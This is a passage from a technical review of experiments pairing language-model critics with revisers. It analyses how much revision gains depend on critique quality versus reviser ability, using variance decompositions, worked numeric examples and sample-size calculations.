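| LLaMA-2-13B | 72.8 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 82.6 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.4 | 89.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | 68.5 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 80.8 | 91.9 |
| UltraCM-13B | 68.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 90.3 |

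Each of the five trained critics beat its untrained version with all five revisers. With LLaMA-3-70B, the reviser not used in training, the improvement ranged from 9.7 to 18.9 points. The benefit of RCO training therefore extended beyond the revisers the critics had trained with.

The ranking of the trained critics changed with the reviser. The critic based on LLaMA-3-8B ranked first with all three LLaMA-2 revisers and last with both LLaMA-3 revisers. Because it has the highest average across revisers, a reader who saw only the averages would choose it even for the LLaMA-3 revisers.

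This reversal needs some caution because each reviser worked on its own initial answers, so the answers changed along with the reviser. A critic based on LLaMA-3-8B may be bad at noticing the kinds of mistakes LLaMA-3 models make. The best and worst critics are also only four to five points apart with the LLaMA-3 revisers, and their order depends on the scoring. GPT-4 also rated the revisions from 1 to 10, and by that measure the LLaMA-3-8B critic was the best of the five, not the worst, with LLaMA-3-8B as reviser, and fourth with LLaMA-3-70B.

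Relative to no critique, all five untrained critics improved the scores of the weakest reviser, LLaMA-2-7B, and lowered those of both LLaMA-3 revisers. The untrained LLaMA-2-7B critic, for example, lowered LLaMA-3-70B's score from 87.5 to 81.5.

Yu and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which LLaMA-2-7B revised the same 200 initial answers using critiques from different critics. Three doctoral students then compared the critiques and the revisions. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B by 66.0% to 15.5%, but the resulting revisions by only 43.0% to 23.5%. Against a critic trained to write critiques that a judge model preferred, the RCO critic led by 8.5 points on critiques and 20.5 on revisions. The students' preferences among critiques thus poorly predicted how much the critiques would help this reviser. The students also agreed with each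 other more often about revisions (74% to 80% of the time) than about critiques (59% to 63%), which is a practical reason to judge critics by revisions.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained two critics for mathematics, one from Qwen2.5-14B and the other from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. (The first author is not the Tang who led RealCritic.) The model each critic was trained from served as its reviser. The training rewarded a critic for correctly judging whether a solution was right. In a later stage, a critic that correctly rejected a wrong solution also received a reward equal to the fraction of the reviser's eight new attempts that were right.

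The results for Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, show how keeping the reviser fixed can help locate a failure. The table compares critics used with that reviser.

| Critic | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|
| None (initial answers) | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B itself | 14.5% |
| Trained on example critiques | 15.0% |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts | 18.5% |
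| Then also rewarded for successful revisions | 21.2% |

The critic trained on examples gave the right verdict on 80.6% of solutions, compared with 51.8% when Qwen2.5-14B judged its own work, yet it hardly improved the revisions. Later critics raised the same reviser's score to 21.2%, so the small improvement was at least partly due to the earlier critic, not just to a reviser too weak to use good feedback. However, the reviser only worked on solutions that the critic rejected, so a critic could also raise the score just by rejecting fewer correct solutions.

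The last critic in the table also had more training than the one before it. When Tang, Xiang and colleagues gave a critic the same amount of extra training with the verdict reward alone, it reached 19.6%, so rewarding successful revisions added about 1.6 points. The advantage was 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on a set of olympiad problems. With the reasoning model as both critic and reviser, the stage that added this reward raised the AIME 2025 score from 55.1% to 56.3%, but the other two scores fell slightly. The ranking of the two training methods was therefore clear with only one of the two revisers.

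RefCritic can't show whether critics would rank the same with different revisers, because it never paired either critic with the other's parent model as the reviser. The two best results, 21.2% and 56.3%, differ mostly because the reasoning model was far better at mathematics to begin with. A test with larger models used only the critic's verdicts, to discard doubtful solutions before a majority vote. The larger models never revised anything, so the test shows that the verdicts helped them, but not whether the written criticism would have.

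### When the critic writes the correction

In RealCritic, the model under test writes both the critique and the correction that is graded, so there is no separate reviser. Tang and colleagues prompt the model to check a solution step by step, stop at the first error, keep the steps before it and continue correctly from there. If the model finds no error, it repeats the solution's answer. About half the solutions are correct, so a model that accepted every solution would score roughly 50%.

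There is a reasonable case for having the critic also write the revision. Tang and colleagues argue that a critique is a means of improving an answer, so it makes little sense to grade it apart from the correction it leads to. The design also suits self-correction, where one model does both jobs anyway. Finally, it avoids having to choose an outside reviser, which might misunderstand a good critique or be unable to carry it out.

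The disadvantage is that changing the critic also changes the reviser, so the benchmark ranks models by the two skills together. When Tang and colleagues used only wrong solutions, LLaMA-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 18.7% on OlympiadBench. When it answered the problems directly, it solved 93.4% on GSM8K and 31.1% on OlympiadBench. The low correction rate on OlympiadBench could mean that the model missed the errors, or that it found them but couldn't do the mathematics needed to fix them.

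Solving ability doesn't fully explain how many wrong solutions a model corrects, though. Qwen2.5-72B-Math was the best of the six tested models at answering directly, averaging 67.6% against 56.0% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. Yet it corrected fewer of the wrong solutions, 37.5% against 41.5%. If the models had ignored the solutions and started again, the better solver should have corrected more. Tang and colleagues also used another model to check whether responses followed the instructions, and human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled responses did. That check can detect a response in the wrong order, but not a model that works out the answer first and then writes a critique to match.

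Each response has the critique and the correction under different headings, so an experimenter could separate the two skills by removing the corrections and giving every model's critiques to the same reviser. If a model scored well with its own corrections but poorly with the common reviser, much of its original score probably came from its ability to solve the problems.

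## What do experiments that pair many critics with many revisers show?

A fixed-reviser experiment ranks critics for one reviser only. A crossed design pairs every critic with every reviser, producing a table of gains with a row for each reviser and a column for each critic. From this table, researchers can calculate how much of the variation in gains is associated with the reviser, how much with the critic, and how much with particular pairs.

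### Splitting the table into effects

The usual model for the gain of reviser i with critic j is

gain_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + (rc)_ij + e_ij

- μ is the average gain over the whole table;
- r_i is the reviser effect, the average gain of reviser i over all critics, minus μ;
- c_j is the critic effect, the average gain with critic j over all revisers, minus μ;
- (rc)_ij is the interaction, the part that belongs to this pair alone;
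- e_ij is noise, such as the luck of which answers the models happened to sample.

Here is an invented table of gains in percentage points, with no noise.

| | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Average | Reviser effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviser | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | −10 |
| Middling reviser | 16 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong reviser | 24 | 30 | 36 | 30 | +10 |
| Average | 16 | 20 | 24 | 20 | |
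| Critic effect | −4 | 0 | +4 | | |

For the strong reviser with critic C, adding the effects predicts a gain of 20 + 10 + 4 = 34. The actual gain is 36, so the interaction is +2. The interaction is +2 or −2 in each corner of the table and zero everywhere else.

Each effect's share of the variance is its sum of squares over all nine cells, divided by the total. The revisers contribute 3 × (10² + 0² + 10²) = 600, the critics 3 × (4² + 0² + 4²) = 96, and the interaction 4 × 2² = 16. The total is 712, which equals the sum of the cells' squared distances from 20. The revisers account for 84.3% of the variance, the critics for 13.5% and the interaction for 2.2%.

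Variance shares are based on squared effects, so they exaggerate the gap between a larger effect and a smaller one. Moving from the worst reviser to the best adds 20 points, 2.5 times the 8 points added by moving from the worst critic to the best, but the revisers' share is more than six times the critics'. A small interaction share can also be misleading. Choosing critic C over critic A adds 4 points for the weak reviser and 12 for the strong one, and the 2.2% interaction share accounts for all of that difference.

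Real tables contain noise, so researchers who measure each pair only once can't separate the interaction from the noise. Running every pair several times would let them estimate the noise from the differences between repeats.

### Thirteen models in both roles

Cupiał and colleagues, whose no-critique results appeared earlier, ran a crossed experiment with thirteen open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families. The models had between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each served as critic to all thirteen revisers, including itself, which gave 169 pairs per task. Every pair worked through 512 problems each from Omni-MATH and Codeforces, 400 from ARC-AGI1 and 300 from BBEH Linguini.

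After each failed attempt, the critic got a prompt to act as a careful tutor, point out the most important mistake and not reveal the final answer. It could not see the correct solution. The exchange could last up to ten attempts, but at each step the models saw the problem and only one earlier round.

Cupiał and colleagues measured the revision gain, which they call the raw gain, and the normalised gain, which is the raw gain divided by the share of problems unsolved after the first attempt. On Codeforces, for example, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68.3% and gained 12.9 points on average over all critics, while Gemma4-31B started at 57.5% and gained 33.6 points. The normalised gains are 41% and 79%, so Gemma4-31B still leads after adjusting for its larger share of unsolved problems.

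Cupiał and colleagues take comparisons like this as evidence that solving a problem at the first attempt and using feedback are separate abilities. But most of Gemma4-31B's lead on Codeforces came from retrying. It gained 27.1 points without any critique, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 9.4. The average critic added only about 6.5 more points for Gemma4-31B and 3.5 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Cupiał and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in raw gain across the whole table is associated with the critic and how much with the reviser. The last column here is 100% minus both shares.

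| Task | Average gain (points) | Reviser | Critic | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 28.3 | 85.8% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Codeforces | 27.2 | 82.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| BBEH Linguini | 10.7 | 79.9% | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 17.8 | 96.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly different ones. The first revision produced 31% to 58% of the total gain, depending on the task, so the shares might be different in an experiment with only one revision.

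At least some of the last column is noise. GPT-OSS-120B's first scores also varied from critic to critic, even though no critique could have affected them. Judging by the published standard errors, the standard deviation of these scores across critics was about 0.7 to 1.8 points, depending on the task.

Critics matter more than a share of 1% to 13% might suggest. For a given reviser, final accuracy was higher with the best critic than with the worst by an average of 15.8 points on Omni-MATH, 16.3 on Codeforces, 11.7 on Linguini and 9.0 on ARC-AGI1. The Linguini gap is very large given that the average final accuracy there was only 14.4%. Luck widens these gaps somewhat, because the best and worst of thirteen equally good critics would still differ by a little over three standard deviations of noise. If final scores are about as noisy as GPT-OSS-120B's first scores, luck alone would produce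 a gap of 2 to 6 points, well short of those observed.

Taking square roots of the variance shares allows the two roles to be compared in points. On the first three tasks, the revisers' average gains were spread about two and a half to three times as widely as the critics'. On ARC-AGI1, they were spread about nine times as widely.

Yang and colleagues found similar ratios with a simpler design. They changed the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at the largest size. In meeting planning with Qwen3 models, changing the critic's size moved the score by at most 9 points, while changing the reviser's size moved it by up to 32. In code optimisation, the largest changes were 4 points for the critic and 50 for the reviser. Across five tasks and two model families, the largest change from varying the reviser's size was between 2.7 and 12.5 times the largest change from varying the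 critic's. This is partly because a reviser that was too small could make answers worse.

Their design fills in only one row and one column of the critic-by-reviser table, so it can't measure interaction, such as whether critic size matters more or less when the reviser is small. Yang and colleagues did repeat the experiment with 14-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in the fixed roles, and changing the critic's size again had the least effect.

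### Are good solvers good critics?

A crossed table would be unnecessary for choosing a critic if models that solve more problems were always better critics. Cupiał and colleagues tested this by ranking the thirteen models by first-attempt accuracy and comparing that order with how well each reviser did under each critic. They scored each pair by its average accuracy over the ten attempts, which rewards early as well as final success. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean the two orders match exactly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

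| Task | Average Spearman correlation | Pairs of critics in which the worse solver was the better critic |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 0.21 | 41.4% |
| Codeforces | 0.53 | 29.9% |
| BBEH Linguini | 0.44 | 33.4% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 0.33 | 35.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the better solver of two models was also the better critic less than 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gemma4-26B was the best critic for 10 of the 13 revisers on Omni-MATH and 8 of the 13 on Codeforces. Yet it solved only about 24% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, compared with about 55% for GPT-OSS-120B.

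First-attempt scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability, though. The small Gemma4-E4B solved about 46% of the same problems on its first attempt, while Qwen3.5-27B solved only 13.5% but reached 72.5% by the tenth attempt using its own critiques. Something other than mathematical ability must have lowered the first-attempt scores of some strong models. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have cut off long reasoning before the model gave an answer. If so, the true link between solving and criticising may be much stronger than 0.21.

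### Is the reviser the bottleneck?

The variance shares don't establish Cupiał and colleagues' conclusion, in the abstract of the workshop version, that improvement is limited mainly by the reviser's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct next attempt. If that conclusion were true, work on better critics would be largely wasted until revisers got better at using critiques.

The shares depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose the three revisers in the invented table averaged gains of 19, 20 and 21 points instead of 10, 20 and 30, with the critic effects and interactions unchanged. The revisers' contribution would fall from 600 to 6, and the critics' share would rise from 13.5% to 81%, even though critic C would be exactly as helpful as before.

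The revisers in Cupiał's pool varied widely in strength. On ARC-AGI1, Llama-1B gained 0.8 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 63.3 when each was paired with its best critic. For a developer choosing among three models of similar strength, the choice of reviser would probably matter much less than the 96% figure implies.

The same thirteen models filled both roles, which supports Cupiał's reading. The critics ranged as widely in size and ability as the revisers, but swapping critics made less difference than swapping revisers. This may be because a capable reviser can ignore a bad critic and still gain from retrying, while a good critic can't write the answer for a reviser that is unable to.

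Retrying causes a second problem, because the reviser effect includes everything a reviser gains without a critique. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gain of any reviser on Omni-MATH, 59.0 points with its best critic, but it gained 49.6 without one. Llama-8B gained 40.8 with its best critic and 15.2 without. Qwen3.5-27B looks like the better user of feedback if judged by total gain, but the critique added only about 9 points to its gain, compared with about 26 for Llama-8B.

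Subtracting each reviser's no-critique gain from its row would fix this without changing the critic effects or interactions. When applied to the published gains for each reviser's best critic, the subtraction removes 56% of the variance between revisers on Omni-MATH, 66% on Codeforces, 81% on Linguini and 76% on ARC-AGI1. If the reviser effects averaged over all critics shrank by the same fractions, the shares would change roughly as follows.

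| Task | Reviser, as published | Reviser, corrected | Critic, as published | Critic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 86% | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Codeforces | 83% | 62% | 10% | 22% |
| BBEH Linguini | 80% | 43% | 13% | 38% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 96% | 86% | 1% | 4% |

This is only an estimate, since the pattern for the best critics may not hold for the rest. The ARC-AGI1 row is the least reliable, because Gemma4-31B's starting scores differed so much between runs and the published comparison leaves out GPT-OSS-120B. The reviser still has the largest share on every task, though on Linguini its share is only slightly larger than the critic's.

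The five-by-five table from Yu and colleagues, given earlier, allows the same correction without guesswork because it includes a score for every critic-reviser pair and a no-critique score for each reviser. Before the correction, the revisers account for 76% of the variance, the five trained critics for 9%, and interaction and noise for 15%. After the correction, the revisers account for 46%, the critics for 20%, and interaction and noise for 34%.

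The order of the revisers also reverses when they are ranked by gain from critiques instead of average score. LLaMA-3-70B has by far the highest average score and LLaMA-2-7B the lowest, but critiques raised LLaMA-2-7B's score by an average of 13.7 points over no critique and LLaMA-3-70B's by only 3.9. LLaMA-3-70B also had much less room to improve. Interaction and noise account for a larger share than the critics do, both before and after the correction. This fits the earlier finding that the ranking of these critics changed with the reviser.

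### How the starting score affects the result

The reviser in Cupiał's experiment also wrote the initial answers, so its effect on the gain depends on how bad those answers were. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment, shows how much the quality of the initial answers can matter. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competitive programming problems, and each model reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned a final program without comments, so it was both critic and reviser. The table pairs each program writer with each reviewer.

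| Writer | Solved before review | Solved after review by Claude | Solved after review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

The gains are 0 and −10 for Claude's programs and +21 and +15 for GPT-5.5's. The writer accounts for 89% of the variance in these gains and the reviewer for 11%. In the final scores, the writer accounts for none of the variance, because both writers' programs averaged exactly 101 solved, and the reviewer accounts for 94%. The writer's large effect on the gain comes entirely from subtracting different starting scores, 106 for Claude's programs and 83 for GPT-5.5's.

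The final scores suggest that Claude was the better reviewer of either model's programs, by 10 problems in one row and 6 in the other. This is a simpler reading than that of Xiang and colleagues, who describe an asymmetry in which Claude should review GPT-5.5's work but not the other way round. The difference between the two mixed pairings, 104 against 96, could be due to chance. Since the reviewers wrote no critiques, the experiment also can't show whether Claude was better at finding errors or just at writing programs.

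Cupiał and colleagues analysed gains, so a model that started low for any reason could appear to have a large reviser effect. Qwen3.5-27B could gain 59 points on Omni-MATH only because it started low, at 13.5%. The choice of reviser would still matter if they had analysed final accuracy, which ranged from 28.3% for Llama-1B to 72.9% for Gemma4-31B with the best critic for each. But final accuracy depends on how good the models are at mathematics as well as how well they use criticism. Giving every reviser the same stored answers would remove the differences in starting score, and comparing each reviser with its own no-critique control would then remove most of the effect of what it could do unaided.

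The short memory in the main experiment may also have limited the critics. In a smaller four-by-four design with Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues let both models see up to five earlier rounds instead of one. On Codeforces, accuracy averaged over the ten attempts rose by about 12 points. It rose by about 21 points where the critic was better than the reviser at solving problems unaided, and by about 5 in the other pairs. Perhaps a strong critic can notice that a reviser keeps making the same mistake. But the reviser also saw the longer history, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the critic.

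### How this fits with the 2023 finding about feedback

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, the expanded version of the study by Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), concluded that poor feedback was what held self-repair back. Cupiał's results show the same pattern for a single reviser, although the emphasis on the reviser seems to contradict that conclusion. The table shows the final accuracy of two revisers on Codeforces.

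| Reviser | No critique | Its own critiques | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 14.5% | 12.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.5% | 82.4% | 86.5% |

Llama-8B did no better with its own critiques than with none, but it did more than three times as well with critiques from Qwen3.5-4B, its best critic. Its poor self-repair results therefore came largely from poor feedback, as Olausson and colleagues found for Code Llama. Even with Qwen3.5-4B's critiques, though, it solved far fewer problems than GPT-OSS-120B did without a critic, so its own ability also limited it.

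Olausson and colleagues kept the reviser the same and asked what better feedback would do for it, whereas Cupiał's variance shares describe how a particular set of revisers and critics differ from one another. Calling either the critic or the reviser the bottleneck requires knowing how much the result improves when that part gets better and the other stays the same. For Llama-8B, the result improves a lot in either case.

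The two revisers in the table also differ less when their gains are measured as a share of the problems each had failed to solve by retrying. The best critic added 31.4 points for Llama-8B and 9.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, which are 37% and 40% of those problems.

The shares also do not limit what critics outside the pool could achieve. In 2023, human explanations led to many more successful repairs than GPT-4's did. In Cupiał's four-by-four design, critics that knew the correct answer more than doubled final accuracy on Linguini.

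It is unclear how much of Llama-8B's improvement came from criticism in the ordinary sense, rather than from critiques that gave the solution away. Cupiał and colleagues had another model read critiques alongside the correct solution to look for such giveaways, and it flagged no more than 5%. But they checked only Omni-MATH and Linguini, with Gemma4-26B as the reviser. On Codeforces, the critics also saw test results, and a critic could follow the prompt and still describe the whole algorithm, leaving the reviser only to write the code.

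An example in the paper from ARC-AGI1, another task the check didn't cover, shows that a critique can work out a puzzle's rule for the reviser without writing out the final grid. Gemma4-31B had to build a cross from four copies of a shape and had flipped two of the copies instead of rotating them. The critic, GPT-OSS-120B, pointed out the mistake and listed the correct rotation for every arm of the cross. Gemma4-31B's next attempt was right.

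### When the generator changes as well

Pan, Phang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, studied whether weak models could help oversee stronger ones. They varied the strength of the model in all three roles on three sets of programming problems: MBPP (short Python exercises), APPS, and DS-1000 (data science). Weaker models' feedback was sometimes as effective as stronger models'. This agrees with the modest critic effects in the other studies, although the reviser may have been unable to use what was better about the stronger models' feedback.

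Feedback and revision consistently improved results on APPS and DS-1000. On MBPP they mainly helped when the generator was weak, probably because stronger generators had already solved most of the exercises. When the same model generates and revises, as in Cupiał's design, a low gain on an easy task could mean either that the model's first answers were already good or that the model is bad at using feedback. Varying the generator separately from the reviser, as Pan and colleagues did, can distinguish these two explanations.

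Researchers can also pair critics and generators from different stages of one model's training. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. They saved copies of the model after 20, 30 and 45 training steps and paired the critic from each with the generator from each, which gives a three-by-three table. They scored the revised pages on WebRise, a benchmark that uses a browser to test whether a page's functions work.

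The score was 38.4 when the critic and generator both came from step 20 and 41.5 when both came from step 45. A later critic or a later generator led to better pages, whichever copy it was paired with. Because all the critics came from the same model, they probably differed less in style and format than critics from different families would, so the result is fairly good evidence that the critic itself had improved. However, moving both copies from step 20 to step 45 raised the score by only 3.1 points.

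The other side of this table is harder to interpret because the reviser always came from the same training step as the generator, so the two changed together. The scores also rate the finished page, so a better first draft raises them even if the revision adds nothing.

Drafts did make a large difference in the same study. Meng and colleagues trained another version of the model to write and revise pages without critiques. The table compares this version with the full system and includes results on a second benchmark, WebGen-Bench.

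| Benchmark and training | First draft | After revision | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRise, trained without critiques | 35.6 | 40.0 | +4.4 |
| WebRise, full system | 39.1 | 41.5 | +2.4 |
| WebGen-Bench, trained without critiques | 22.6 | 26.7 | +4.1 |
| WebGen-Bench, full system | 34.2 | 38.9 | +4.7 |

On WebRise the full system gained less from revision than the version without critiques, and it finished ahead only because its drafts were better. On WebGen-Bench it finished 12.2 points ahead, but its drafts were already 11.6 points ahead. All three roles share one set of weights, so learning to criticise pages may have taught the model to write better ones. To separate the reviser's progress from the generator's, Meng and colleagues would have had to vary each role's training step independently, which takes 27 combinations instead of nine.

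## When does the choice of reviser hide differences between critics?

A good critic and a bad one can lead to similar scores when the reviser is strong enough to reach a ceiling or weak enough to stay at a floor. A fixed-reviser experiment therefore compares critics well only if its reviser's skill is between these extremes.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Every initial answer contains one error. The reviser fixes the error unaided with probability p₀. Otherwise it succeeds only if the critique is correct, which has probability d, and if it turns that critique into a correct change, which has probability u (its uptake). The chance of success is

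p₀ + (1 − p₀)du.

If two critics have accuracies d₁ and d₂ and share a reviser, their scores differ by

(1 − p₀)u(d₂ − d₁).

The measured difference between the critics is therefore the true difference multiplied by (1 − p₀)u. This factor is close to zero at a ceiling, where p₀ is near 1, and at a floor, where u is near 0. The table compares critics that are right 40% and 80% of the time.

| Reviser | p₀ | u | Score with worse critic | Score with better critic | Difference (points) | Errors needed per critic |
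|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.10 | 8.8% | 12.6% | 3.8 | 1,035 |
| Middling | 0.20 | 0.80 | 45.6% | 71.2% | 25.6 | 55 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 93.8% | 97.6% | 3.8 | 444 |

The better critic is right twice as often as the worse one in every row, a gap of 40 points. But with either the weak or the strong reviser, the two critics' scores differ by only 3.8 points.

The last column is the number of errors an experimenter would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It follows the approach to sample sizes that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for testing language models. With s₁ and s₂ as the two scores, the formula here is

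n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)².

This calculation assumes one critique and one revision per error, and that the errors are independent and equally hard. It also uses a normal approximation, which is rough for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. The experiment needs fewer errors with the strong reviser than with the weak one because the strong reviser's scores are closer to the end of the scale, where they vary less by chance.

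Comparing the critics error by error, as the fixed-reviser protocol does, can reduce these numbers. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, explains that when outcomes are either right or wrong, only the items on which two conditions disagree show which condition is better. In the most favourable case, the reviser succeeds with the better critic on every error where it succeeds with the worse one. The comparison would then need about 200 errors with the weak or the strong reviser, and 20 to 30 with the middling one. Sampling more answers per question also helps, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. That is still about twice the 3.8 points in the table.

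A no-critique control doesn't remove the problem. Subtracting p₀ leaves a critique-specific gain of (1 − p₀)du, which is 3.8 points for the worse critic and 7.6 for the better one with either reviser. This ratio correctly reflects that the better critic is twice as accurate, but a ratio of two such small gains is very sensitive to noise. Dividing by 1 − p₀, the share of errors the reviser can't fix alone, corrects for the strong reviser's ceiling, giving 38% and 76%, but not for the weak reviser's floor, where the results are only 4% and 8%.

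The best reviser for comparing critics would follow advice well but be unable to do the task alone. Few models are like this, because stronger models tend to be better at both following advice and doing the task. If p₀ and u were always equal, for example, the factor (1 − p₀)u would peak at 0.25, when both are 0.5.

### Ceilings and floors in real experiments

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* includes an experiment that closely resembles the model. The researchers had Gemini-3-Flash insert four kinds of error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing step, into answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote three comments on each error, one explaining how to fix it, one only identifying the problem, and one stating only that the answer was wrong. Two models then revised the answers, and a judge model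 checked whether they had fixed the error.

| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The best and worst feedback are 5.9 points apart with Gemini-3-Flash, the stronger reviser, and 21.3 points apart with Qwen3-8B, the weaker one. But without feedback, Gemini-3-Flash left only 13.7% of errors unfixed, while Qwen3-8B left 50.8%. As a share of those unfixed errors, the differences are 43% and 42%. The contrast between the revisers is therefore almost entirely due to how many errors were left for feedback to fix. The two also made similar use of feedback. When given an explanation of the fix, Gemini-3-Flash fixed 68% of its remaining errors and Qwen3-8B fixed 62%.

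The close agreement may be partly luck. The researchers tested the two weaker kinds of feedback on only 400 of the 2,000 altered answers, and the paper's text gives Qwen3-8B's success rate without feedback as 42.7%, not 49.2%. The errors may also have been unusually easy for Gemini-3-Flash to spot because it had inserted them.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives an early example of a floor. The task was to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence, and the instructions named the words, so the feedback was as clear as it could be. Of the GPT-3 models tested, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. If any of the smaller models had been the reviser, a perfect critic would have scored about the same as a useless one.

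A strong reviser doesn't always hide bad critics, because a wrong critique can do harm, which the simple model ignores. Suppose a wrong critique makes the reviser abandon a fix it would otherwise have made, with probability h. The difference between two critics becomes

[(1 − p₀)u + p₀h](d₂ − d₁).

With h = 0.2, the strong reviser in the first table would show a difference of 11 points instead of 3.8. It has more correct fixes to lose than a weak reviser does.

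Jin and colleagues found signs that critique quality still mattered when Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, revised its answers using critiques from a smaller model. They counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. When they allowed more attempts, random critiques did worse than the small model's usual ones, and the worst critiques did worse still. With 16 attempts, the worst critiques led to a score of 83.3%, slightly below what Phi-4 achieved alone. These differences were visible even though extra attempts normally bring a reviser closer to its best possible score.

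### Why did larger critics help so little?

Yang and colleagues, whose size comparisons appeared earlier, found that even a much larger critic improved results only slightly. They used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. Each answer was critiqued and revised once. The tasks were planning meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic), speeding up programs (PIE) and supplying a missing sentence in a story. There were 320 puzzles and 500 examples of each of the other tasks.

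The first four columns of figures in the table give the difference between the highest and lowest scores when only the critic's size or only the reviser's size changed. The last column gives the smallest Qwen3 critic's gain over a no-critique control, averaged once across generator sizes and once across reviser sizes.

| Task | Critic, Qwen3 | Reviser, Qwen3 | Critic, Gemma 3 | Reviser, Gemma 3 | Gain from smallest critic |
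|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 9.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| News summaries | 8.0 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 16.8 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 3.9 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| PIE | 4.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| Missing sentence | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

The figures are percentage points, except on the last task, where GPT-4 rated how well the sentence fitted the story.

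Yang and colleagues conclude that performance is highly insensitive to critic size, although even the smallest critic is better than none. This is fair when the effect of critic size is compared with that of reviser size. But it is better to compare the further gain from a better critic with the gain from the smallest one, which shows how much critiques contributed to begin with. In the simple model, the smallest critic adds (1 − p₀)ud₁ and a better one adds a further (1 − p₀)u(d₂ − d₁). Dividing the second by the first gives (d₂ − d₁)/d₁, which does not depend on the reviser.

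By this measure, the critic's size mattered a good deal on some tasks. In meeting planning, the 9-point range between critics is nearly as large as the smallest critic's contribution, so the best critic may have helped almost twice as much as the smallest. It may have helped about two and a half times as much in news summaries and about 40% more on PIE. These estimates are rough because they assume that the smallest critic scored lowest, and they combine ranges from the largest generator and reviser with gains averaged over other sizes.

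The range on PIE could also be mostly noise. If revisions from two critics had different outcomes on 10% of the 500 programs, a paired test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The results are therefore compatible with critic size having either no effect or a modest effect on PIE.

Yang and colleagues consider two explanations for the flat curve. The critiques may have differed little in quality, or the reviser may not have used the extra information in the better ones.

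To examine the first, they graded 50 critiques from the smallest Qwen3 critic and 50 from the largest on each task. A grade of 5 meant complete and correct, 4 correct with omissions, 3 imperfect but not misleading, and 1 or 2 misleading. On ZebraLogic, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques and 70% of the largest's were not misleading. When the largest critic was misleading, the smallest usually was too. The largest critic's main advantage was noticing more errors.

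This weakly supports the first explanation. The ZebraLogic percentages amount to 32 critiques against 35, and with samples this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in the smaller critic's favour to 24 in the larger's. Counting every rating from 3 to 5 as "not misleading" also groups critiques that find one error with critiques that find two. That difference can decide the result in meeting planning, where a plan with any remaining error scores zero.

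On PIE, the prompt may have made the critics more alike. It includes a sample critique of an optimised program, but the sample objects to a slow step that appears only in the original program. Critics of every size may have copied this mistake and criticised the wrong code.

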